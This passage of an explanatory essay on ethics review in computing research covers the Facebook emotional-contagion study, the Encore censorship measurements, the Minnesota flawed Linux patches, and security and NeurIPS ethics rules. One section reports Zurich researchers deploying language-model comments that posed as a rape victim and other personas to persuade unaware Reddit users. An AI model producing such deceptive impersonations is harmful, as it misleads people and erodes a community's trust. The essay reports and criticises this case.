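The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. In the scenario about retirement plans, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test, close to the 38.8% expected if nobody objected to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that the experiment should be compared with the policy each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had judged only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the least-liked policy by pairing answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked policies, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They left out the hospital and drug scenarios, which they thought had other design flaws. For example, only the director running the experiment seemed to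 withhold a life-saving measure from some patients for no reason.

Meyer's group then asked each person about all three options, in five studies with 1,955 people (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*). In four of the five, participants rated the experiment below even their less preferred policy, and 24% of all participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This answers the dessert argument for those four scenarios. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% ranking the experiment as the worst option and 37% as the best.

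Researchers still dispute how far the result extends. A team led by Mazar reproduced the original finding but got different results when it varied the scenarios, so it concluded that the aversion was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the variations had changed too much to support that conclusion.

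Even if the aversion is real, it may not explain the anger at Facebook. None of the nine fields in the 2019 studies was a social network, and Meyer's argument applies only if both versions being compared are acceptable on their own. Dietvorst and colleagues thought Facebook's altered feed was not. Few users would want a feed that hid up to 90% of their friends' cheerful posts, and Facebook was not proposing to launch one for everybody. Meyer is right that the ordinary feed also affects people and that nobody outside the company reviews it, but that is at least as good a reason to examine the ordinary feed as to leave the experiments unexamined.

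### Complaints, boards and bills

Grimmelmann and a Maryland colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked PNAS to retract the paper, the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Facebook, and the federal Office for Human Research Protections to examine Cornell's reasoning. Grimmelmann published the requests in The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014). The same day, Grimmelmann learned that Cornell had promised the government to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research, which weakened the office's claim to jurisdiction.

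They then turned to Maryland, where a 2002 law applies the federal rules regardless of who funds the research. Their letter to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, accused both Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of "blatant violation", according to MediaPost. OkCupid had admitted lying to some users about how well they matched, to see what would happen. Facebook replied that neither the federal rules nor the Maryland law was designed for research done "under these circumstances".

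Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* criticized the complaint, arguing that Grimmelmann's reading would make a soft drink company seek approval for a taste test. It also argued that Facebook wanted to improve its product, not to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Kramer and colleagues had described their experiment as a routine Facebook test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. But they had also presented it as evidence about how human emotions spread, which is general knowledge in the ordinary sense.

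No ruling settled the question. Gansler told reporters that the companies had stopped the tests and that the state wanted to talk to them about notice and opting out, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Two years later, Schroeder still described formal legal action as a possibility. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which had also taken no formal action by then. Privacy regulators in Britain and France had opened inquiries.

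In 2013, the year before the paper appeared, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed "consumer subject review boards", small committees inside companies that would review studies of customers in advance, much as an IRB does for a university. Calo offered this as a thought experiment, and no law has required such boards. Grimmelmann proposed making similar review compulsory by extending the Common Rule to corporate research on social media users, with internal boards to apply it. Dingwall argued instead that Facebook's example showed universities had little need for most of their own review of social science. Facebook did set up a more formal internal process. The textbook section *Emotional Contagion* in *Bit by Bit* records the worry that the outcry taught companies to keep experimenting but stop publishing.

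The DETOUR Act, a bill against deceptive online design, went further in Congress than any other proposal. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in April 2019. In 2014, Warner had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate a Facebook experiment, according to Augusta Free Press' *Warner, Fischer tout support for protecting consumers against dark patterns online*. The bill would have barred large online companies from dividing users into groups for behavioral experiments without their informed consent, according to a summary by Senator Warner's office (2019). It would also have required companies to disclose such experiments to users and the public at least every 90 days, and to create an internal "Independent Review Board".

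The bill would have covered both research and product testing, because its duties did not depend on federal funding or on whether a company meant to contribute to knowledge. A company could not have avoided them by keeping its results secret. The bill's weakness was that a company's own review board would have judged its experiments.

The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in December 2021 with support from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser (Senator Warner's office, 2021). They reintroduced it again in July 2023 with the same requirement for a review board (Senator Warner's office, 2023). None of the three bills became law, and the last lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

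## What happened when university boards did look at computing experiments?

Cornell's board never judged Facebook's experiment itself, so that case is poor evidence of how a board handles a computing study it knows about. Three other studies are better evidence. In each, researchers used or deceived people online without their knowledge, and a university board looked at the project without stopping it.

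### Encore and the visitors' browsers

To find out which websites a government blocks, researchers usually need volunteers in that country to install special software, and few people do. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) described a method that doesn't require this. The owner of an ordinary website adds one line of code to a page. When someone visits the page, the code makes the visitor's browser silently request something small, such as an icon, from a second site and report whether it arrived. If the request keeps failing in one country but succeeds elsewhere, that country is probably blocking the second site.

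At least 17 website owners installed the code. By January 2015 the two researchers had 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including at least 1,000 from China and more than 100 from Iran. The visitors had not agreed to take part. A censor watching the network could mistake each request for an attempt by the visitor to open a forbidden site.

The researchers talked informally with the review board at Georgia Tech, where the project began, before they collected any data. The conclusion was that Encore was not human subjects research and did not merit formal review. They began on 13 March 2014 with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Five days later they started discussing the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and by 5 May they had cut the list to icons from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers contact constantly anyway because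 so many pages carry their buttons and videos. The textbook Bit by Bit credits such conversations with the change. No rule required the researchers to seek this advice, and the change, which did the most to protect visitors, came after the riskier measurements.

University boards were asked about Encore twice more. When reviewers at a measurement conference were skeptical, the researchers asked Georgia Tech's board for a formal review, and in September 2014 it declined. Feamster then moved to Princeton, and the program chairs of SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, asked for that university's view. In February 2015 Princeton's board also said that Encore was not human subjects research. Both boards gave the reason that Encore did not collect or analyze personally identifiable information. Burnett and Feamster themselves wrote that Encore was "clearly capable of exposing its users to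 some level of risk".

SIGCOMM published the paper with a first-page statement that its program committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. The committee said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not gone to their boards, or if the boards had found the work unethical. But the boards had said only that the project was outside their remit. The committee treated this answer about jurisdiction as at least a weak answer about ethics, so no one formally examined the visitors' safety until the measurements were over.

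In *No Encore for Encore?*, Narayanan and Zevenbergen agreed with the boards that Encore did not meet the existing definition of human-subjects research. On a narrow reading, the data described censorship systems and not the people whose browsers collected it. But they objected to the definition itself, which comes from medical and behavioral research. Its drafters probably did not foresee an experiment that leads somebody else, in this case the censor, to collect information about a person. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also noted that little was known about how much danger people faced. Roger Dingledine, who leads the Tor Project, which makes software for getting around censorship, had said that governments rarely punish people who only read forbidden material, but his statement is weak evidence to justify enrolling people in 170 countries.

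### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether it would get past them. They deceived the maintainers, who check contributed code before accepting it. The paper on these "hypocrite commits" came out the following February, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

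The researchers applied to the university's review board only after sending the patches, too late for its decision to protect any maintainer. The board decided that the study was not research on people, and the researchers reported receiving a letter of exemption. Those are different decisions under the Common Rule, since an exempt study is still research on human subjects.

This decision is harder to defend than the ones on Encore. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a test proposed by the security researcher Simson Garfinkel: whether an experiment would still be useful if a random process had produced the data instead of a human. Encore would have worked just as well with robots visiting the web pages, but the Minnesota study needed people because its purpose was to learn what human reviewers would miss. The best defense of the board is that the researchers were studying how a software project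 handles contributions, not the individuals in it, a distinction like the one Kaushik and colleagues drew for crowdworkers. But the researchers wrote to particular maintainers and recorded their responses, which looks a lot like obtaining information about people by interacting with them.

The outcry came in April 2021, after another developer at the university posted a faulty patch from an experimental code-checking tool and the Linux developers suspected that the deception was continuing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases, banned all contributions from the university, and its computer science department halted the research, according to MetaFilter's *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021). Linux developers also began removing the university's earlier patches. They stopped removing most of them once it was clear that the contributors had acted in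 good faith, as destinyland reported in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

In May the University of Minnesota's computer science department apologized for the "concerns and extra work" caused by its "inappropriately designed" project (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). The university did not change its definition of "human subject", according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The same reader wrote that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, had paid for the work. If so, the study met the Common Rule's funding test, and the board's reading of "human subject" kept it from ordinary review.

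### AI commenters on Reddit

In the third case, the board saw the plan early enough and noticed what was wrong with it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The researchers, posing as ordinary users, wanted to measure how persuasive the models were. The University of Lausanne counts nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 threads. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, citing the moderators and a draft of the paper.

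The researchers' accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

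The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the study in April 2024, seven months before the first comments. Swissinfo reported that it was one of four studies in a larger project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, and the only one with AI bots. A university spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell participants and broke the rules. They maintained that "an unaware setting was necessary", and RNZ (2025) reported that the committee had acknowledged this. If it had, its advice to inform people "as much as possible" gave the researchers a good deal of discretion, but they were still acting against its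 advice when they broke the platform's rules.

The university explained that the committee's recommendations were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project. This fits the committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). The committee examines a project when its leader applies, and gives a positive, negative or conditional opinion. The rules give it no power to halt a study or check whether the researchers have met its conditions. An American board reviewing federally funded research could have withheld approval until the plan changed.

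The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but refused to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said that the company was considering legal action. After this, the university said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

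Whether the risks were minimal depends on whose risks are counted. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, thought that deceiving people without their consent could not be low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried about the forum, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop arguing in earnest. The committee's standard questions mostly concern harm to individual participants, so it can easily miss damage to a community's trust. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people in a study must be informed of its risks even if those are low.

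The committee promised to review such projects more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. Its application guide, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires researchers who have deceived people to tell them so as soon as data collection ends. It also bars researchers from registering a study after data collection has begun, which would have prevented a late decision like Minnesota's. Its self-assessment form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. Researchers may depart from local rules, but they must weigh and justify doing so. If an answer raises concern, the form only recommends that they apply to the committee.

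### Did the boards lack the knowledge to judge?

Computer scientists often blame the boards' ignorance of computing. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), Amin, Athar and colleagues interviewed 16 members of one European research group that studies how the internet works. One described a board set up for a medical faculty that had no computer scientist on it and "no idea what we were talking about". Another gave Encore as the classic example, saying that a board used to psychology experiments checked for upsetting images and overlooked the possibility that a browser's request could endanger someone under a repressive government.

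The complaint is plausible, but it rests on interviews with 16 people from a single group about the boards that regulate them. The details of Encore only partly support it. Princeton's research integrity office knew enough about browsers to point out that users already have little control over the traffic they generate, an argument that Burnett and Feamster adopted. Nobody knew how the police in Iran or China treat a record of one failed request, and a computer scientist on the board would not have known either. One interviewee doubted that a board could judge risks that measurement researchers found hard to assess. In Zurich, the chair could call in outside experts, and the committee identified the main problems anyway.

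So the limits on what the boards could consider or do explain more than their expertise does. The American boards asked whether the researchers were collecting data about people and, when the answer was no, did not ask whether the experiment could hurt anyone. The Menlo Report, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for computing research, had already suggested treating such work as "human-harming research", whoever the data are about. Zurich's committee could consider possible harm but could not make the researchers accept its conclusions.

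### The case against tighter review

A board that stretched the definition to reach Encore would have been claiming a power over research that regulators had not given it. Extending the definition to everyone an experiment might affect would also bring in a huge amount of harmless work, such as the small test messages that networking researchers routinely send across the whole internet. One researcher whom Amin and colleagues interviewed said that getting consent for such a scan would mean contacting the administrators of 60,000 networks, which would take years. The same researcher had gone through three rounds of ethics review for one project, and the first approval lasted four months. Another interviewee warned that researchers who refused to risk any harm "might not do any research".

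Burnett and Feamster made a stronger argument against asking for consent in Encore. They said that explaining cross-site requests to visitors in dozens of languages would have shrunk the study drastically, and that measuring censorship would again have depended on activists who put themselves in danger. They also argued that consent could make visitors less safe, because a person who had agreed to take part could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. Narayanan and Zevenbergen replied that deniability may offer little protection in a country without fair trials.

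Encore's researchers cut their list of sites out of caution, which limited what they could learn. The system still detected the blocking of YouTube in Pakistan, Iran and China, and of Twitter and Facebook in China and Iran, but other researchers had already documented all of that. Encore's researchers would have learned most from sites such as those of human rights groups, which were also the most likely to get a visitor into trouble. A strict board would have prevented discoveries as well as risks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to allow the original list.

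This argument is much harder to make for the other two studies, because the researchers could have asked someone for permission. Researchers who cannot get consent from every participant can sometimes seek it from a representative and tell the participants afterwards. The Minnesota team could have approached the leaders of the Linux project, who might have agreed to a test without telling their reviewers. The moderators of r/changemyview had helped with earlier studies and said they were happy to work with researchers who came to them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. A study on live users can answer questions that a downloaded copy cannot, and the moderators might well have refused the Zurich experiment, but the chance that a community will refuse is a poor reason not to ask.

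## Why did computing not build a review system of its own, and why did security research go further?

The law does not require ethics review for most computing research, but a profession can set stricter rules of its own. Computing researchers publish mainly at conferences, and conference organizers could have rejected any paper that no outsider had reviewed for ethics, but they seldom did. People in the field offer several explanations, some better supported by the evidence than others.

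### Counting the papers that report review

The best recent count comes from security research. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) checked all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Of the 116 papers that studied people, 99 mentioned a review board's approval, compared with only 52 (5%) of the other 1,038.

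This fits the explanation that computing researchers treat data and machines as things, and so don't think review is meant for their work. Amin and colleagues heard the same from the internet measurement researchers they interviewed. One said that public routing data involved "no immediate humans". Another disagreed, pointing out that an internet address and a device type can reveal that somebody in the Middle East is using a particular kind of phone.

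Contact with people isn't enough to prompt a review, though. Very few of the language-processing papers that used crowdworkers mentioned a board's approval or an exemption. The researchers dealt with people all the time but probably thought of them as labor.

The 5% figure is an imperfect measure of researchers' indifference because review boards also distinguish studies of people from studies of machines. A researcher who asks about a study of machines may be told that it is outside the board's remit, as happened with Encore.

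### Deadlines, companies and codes

The 99 security papers that reported approval met the same conference deadlines as the rest, so deadlines do not make review impossible, though some blame them for leaving little time for a committee. Deadlines may still steer researchers away from projects that need review. One of Amin's interviewees said that time limits affect the kind of research a project can include, and a count of published papers would miss any study dropped for this reason.

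The Common Rule misses so much computing research because companies do so much of it. But conferences can set the same conditions for a company's paper as for a university's, so this doesn't explain why they asked for so little. University researchers also ran Encore, the Linux experiment and the Reddit experiment.

Computing has professional codes, but they don't require members to get approval before starting a project. The IEEE, an engineering society, adopted a code in 1974, and the current code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) dates from 2018. Both include duties to avoid harm and respect privacy. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite a study by McNamara's group which found that such codes had no significant effect on professionals' decisions. Medicine had a code too, but American hospitals were not required to have review boards until the Public Health Service made them a condition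 of its grants.

That points to the lack of an enforcer, probably the most important explanation after the definition of a human subject. Federal agencies fund computing research, but their rule covers only studies of people. Conferences were the natural enforcers for everything else, and they were slow to act. In 2024, ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) had the least detailed ethics guidance in its call for papers and the smallest share of papers mentioning ethics. This is weak evidence that conference guidance matters, since the conferences attract different kinds of work.

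### Harm done by other people

Another explanation is that computing researchers blame harm on those who misuse a technology, not on those who build it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) offers a way to test this by examining 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Security testers do this kind of work for their clients, but the same agents can be used against anyone.

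Fifty-seven percent of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent it, while 91% described how they had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment. Twenty-one papers released their code, and four withheld it for security reasons or restricted access.

Thirty-nine of the papers made a reasonable case for releasing such tools, arguing that skilled testers are scarce and that defenders need cheaper ways to find their own weaknesses. Authors may also have taken precautions they didn't write down. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers mention misuse but see dealing with it as somebody else's job.

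None of the 54 papers reported a full review by an ethics board. Happe and Cito thought nine might have benefited from one. Their count is generous because it includes four papers whose agents only attacked a practice system over the public internet. A board could have asked about accidental damage to strangers' computers, but under the Common Rule it should not have considered later misuse of the research.

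### Botnets and the Menlo Report

Security researchers found it harder to separate studying machines from studying people, because their methods often resemble the crimes they study. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. To understand one, a researcher may have to join it. A botnet took over a test system belonging to one of Amin's interviewees, and the system began receiving data from real users' infected machines. The researcher threw the data away.

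By 2009, researchers were arguing openly about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate a botnet. Hantke and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, trace the later rules to this dispute. David Dittrich, Michael Bailey and Sven Dietrich proposed community standards in 2009, and workshops followed. Dittrich and Bailey then helped write the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012.

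The Menlo Report adopted Belmont's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also widened the group of people whose interests count, whereas Belmont is mainly about the subjects a researcher recruits. Menlo's companion volume argued that research on information technology moves faster and reaches far more people than medical research, and can harm people who are not its subjects. In a botnet study, those people would include the owners of the infected computers. Researchers can't identify these owners to ask for consent, so they would have to work out in advance what the study might do to them and reduce the risk.

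Nobody had to follow this advice. The report changed no regulation, and the boards that were asked about Encore afterwards still applied the old definition of a human subject. Hantke and colleagues found that none of the four leading security conferences mentioned the report in a call for papers until 2022. Their interviewees thought it was hard to act on and too tied to the problems of its time. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found only 36 papers from 2024 that named the report, although 251 discussed matters that fit its principles. The department has since archived the report without replacing it.

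### How the conferences came to review ethics

The leading security conferences are USENIX Security, CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In the 2000s their program committees, which choose the papers, were small enough to meet in one room, and members raised ethical concerns as they came up. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and CCS and S&P in 2017.

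In 2022, after the Linux experiment, S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. S&P had accepted the paper on that experiment for its 2021 conference before the authors withdrew it. USENIX Security's committee began with 15 experienced members of the program committee. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two ethics committee members examine it and question the authors. The committee then makes a recommendation, but only the program chairs can reject a paper. NDSS now has a committee too, while CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

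Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed named the Linux paper as a reason for these changes. One senior member thought it was only "a catalyst" at a time when society as a whole was becoming more sensitive to ethics. Interviewees also mentioned that many countries have no review boards, that researchers had arrived from fields where ethics review was normal, and that submissions had more than doubled since 2020, so reviewers no longer met in one room to discuss them.

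Security could also enforce ethical standards more easily because so much of the field's prestige is concentrated in four conferences. Two interviewees dismissed the worry that researchers would publish a rejected paper elsewhere, since a paper at a lesser venue does little for a career. But the threat of rejection is weaker when the four conferences disagree, and one interviewee knew of a paper that one of them had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

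These committees review a study after it is over, which was also the main weakness of Encore's conference review. Junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like advice earlier. Senior members replied that a conference had once offered this, but too few people used it. The researchers who most needed advice may not have realized that their work raised an ethical question.

### The mandatory section

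The same reasoning led USENIX to require an ethics section in every paper submitted to its 2025 security conference, whatever the subject. One person Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that the most ethical problems are in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". An optional section would not reach those authors.

Many authors were unprepared for the requirement. The conference rejected more than 20% of the papers in its first submission cycle without full review, mainly because the ethics section was missing. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the chairs' totals for breaches of any submission rule, which were 245 rejections in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions over the year. If both first-cycle figures count the same rejections, that cycle had fewer than about 1,225 papers, and the rejection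 rate in the second was around 9% or lower. Authors evidently learned to include the section. The figures don't show whether their research became more ethical, because the chairs checked whether the section was there and did not judge what the researchers had done.

The rules became more detailed for 2026. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) told authors to identify everyone the research might affect, from the research team to society at large, and to describe the possible harms to them, including violations of rights that cause no tangible damage. Authors also had to explain what they had done to reduce the harms and why they had decided to do the research and to publish it. The guidelines warn that sometimes the most ethical choice is to do neither. They also state that a board's approval does not replace this analysis, because boards "are not expected to understand computer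 security research well".

This inquiry is much broader than an IRB's and includes the effects of publication that the Common Rule excludes from a board's review. But the authors conduct it themselves, in an appendix of up to one page, and the chairs could reject a paper if that appendix had the wrong title.

### What researchers think the rules are for

Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, going back to 1998, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. They wanted to know what the rules were meant to achieve, since no conference had clearly explained this.

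Nearly everyone gave more than one answer. Some wanted to prevent experiments or their published results from harming the outside world. Most also wanted to make the research community more aware of ethics and guide individual authors. One chair called some of the rules "a pedagogical exercise". Others mentioned the field's reputation or protecting organizers from legal liability. The two people who never mentioned educating the community both thought there was little left to do.

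The mandatory ethics section comes too late to prevent harm, because researchers write it after the experiment is over. There is some evidence that it teaches them, though. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference.

Their complaints were mostly about how the conferences ran the system. Half said the rules kept changing from year to year. Theorists and cryptographers did not know what to write. A former chair said of the mandatory section that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", largely because of the rejections on formal grounds.

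Another senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would produce mere compliance, and compared it to the elaborate password rules that lead people to reuse weak passwords. There were already signs of this, as two junior researchers admitted to copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. One of Amin's interviewees called such sections "a fig leaf". Two people out of 20 are too few to show how common the practice is, and people who volunteer for a study of ethics are probably more conscientious than most. But a language model can easily produce a page in the required form, so the presence of a section is now poor evidence that its authors thought about the ethics of their work.

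Hantke and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the section mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions, and having the conferences adopt shared rules. They have opened a public wiki to start that work. Their interviewees also strongly favored adding outside ethics experts to the committees. USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical members in 2025, and two interviewees said this worked well.

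### The rules in 2026

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six security conferences, the main four plus the European edition of S&P (EuroS&P) and the Asian edition of CCS (AsiaCCS). In the table, "conditional" means the conference encouraged an item or required it only for some papers, and a dash means it set no such requirement.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Possible misuse | Ethics board's decision |
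|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

All six conferences reserved the right to reject a paper over ethics, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS gave authors only a sentence or two of explanation. None required every paper to report a review board's decision or to discuss misuse, the most important danger for an AI agent built to break into computers. CCS told authors in its 2026 template that a board's approval was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. That is sensible for researchers who have no board, but it means reviewers must rely mainly on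 the authors' own account.

USENIX has already dropped the strictest of these rules, after applying it to only two conferences. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised in July, made the ethics appendix optional for the 2027 conference, though "strongly encouraged". USENIX now expects that most papers will use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can still reject one.

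Making the appendix optional should reduce empty statements, and it answers the complaint that the misconduct of a few had created work for everybody. But it removes the one feature meant for authors who don't see that their work raises an ethical question, since they are the least likely to write an optional appendix. Reviewers now have to catch those papers, and some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethics. One interviewee suggested that the ethics committee should also check a random sample of the papers that nobody had flagged.

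## What happened when NeurIPS made every author write an impact statement?

The ethics rules at security conferences grew out of experiments that put strangers at risk. Most machine learning papers describe no such experiment, and people in that field worried about what others might later do with the results. In 2018, twelve computing researchers proposed a way to make authors address those later uses. In *It's Time to Do Something*, an archived copy of their blog post, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers promised benefits in nearly every paper and grant application but left out the harms, as if doctors wrote about cures and never about side effects.

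They proposed that peer reviewers, who already decide which papers appear, require authors to discuss the likely bad consequences of their work as rigorously as the good ones, with citations. This would need no new committee. Someone who built a new crowdwork system, for example, would have to address the very low pay on existing platforms, perhaps by designing the system to prevent it or by calling for changes to minimum wage law.

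Hecht and colleagues thought a conference should publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed it would do more harm than good. The penalty would come later, when universities considered the researcher's choice of projects in hiring and promotion, much as they now consider plagiarism. Hecht told Quartz, in *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, that having to spell out negative impacts in paper after paper is "going to affect people's decisions".

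Hecht and colleagues expected four difficulties. The main one was that nobody can predict how others will use a technology, but they replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. Authors and reviewers might also disagree about what counts as a harm, but in many cases authors would only have to list the impacts, and reviewers would not have to agree with them. The field would need time to develop standards, and some early papers might bear an unfair share of the burden, which Hecht and colleagues considered minimal next to the benefits. Finally, some authors would paste in stock phrases, which Hecht and colleagues thought would still be better than saying nothing.

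### The 2020 rule

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, adopted a version of the idea two years later. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, both good and bad. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit.

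Authors got little more help than that. The organizers linked to the 2018 proposal, two unofficial guides and one earlier paper with a similar passage, but published no criteria for a good statement, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021).

The organizers also sent mixed messages about what was at stake. They assured authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but the call for papers allowed them to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for instance if its main purpose was to cause injury. An author gained nothing by writing a good statement, and one who wrote frankly about a serious harm might fear prompting a reviewer to flag the paper. The fear was mostly unfounded, since only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went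 to the conference's new ethics reviewers, and the conference rejected four of those.

### What authors did with it

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) of the Montreal company Element AI surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper that year. Most of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. Nearly nine in ten did not know how reviewers were supposed to judge it, yet 16 felt confident that theirs was adequate.

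One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise had made them think. Overall, respondents opposed "broader impact" as the framing for the requirement by 56% to 44%, and 92% said examples would have helped them most. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through social media, email lists and chat channels, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. They noted that no IRB had assessed their survey. A university board would probably have exempted an anonymous questionnaire, but the lack of review is a small example of how rarely company research goes to a board.

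The statements are better evidence than the survey. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, in the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

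About 10% of authors effectively opted out. The organizers had allowed this for very theoretical work, and the differences between fields were large:

| Main subject | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Differences between employers were small. Authors opted out of the statement for 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely industry ones, but the industry figure comes from only eight opt-outs. Among applied papers, statements averaged 223 words in language processing, even excluding the GPT-3 paper, and 166 in computer vision. The gap is surprising because computer vision includes face recognition and much of the technology behind deepfakes.

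Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors were willing to name harms. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and a fifth had none for "negative". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a harm or a benefit without using any of those words. But the result is consistent with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found when they read 300 randomly ordered statements and sorted their contents into themes. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and others added a single caveat at the end.

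Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of the 300 statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. These figures overstate how often authors admitted a risk, because they also count authors who said their method would improve privacy or save energy. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but only 24% indicated who should address the problems.

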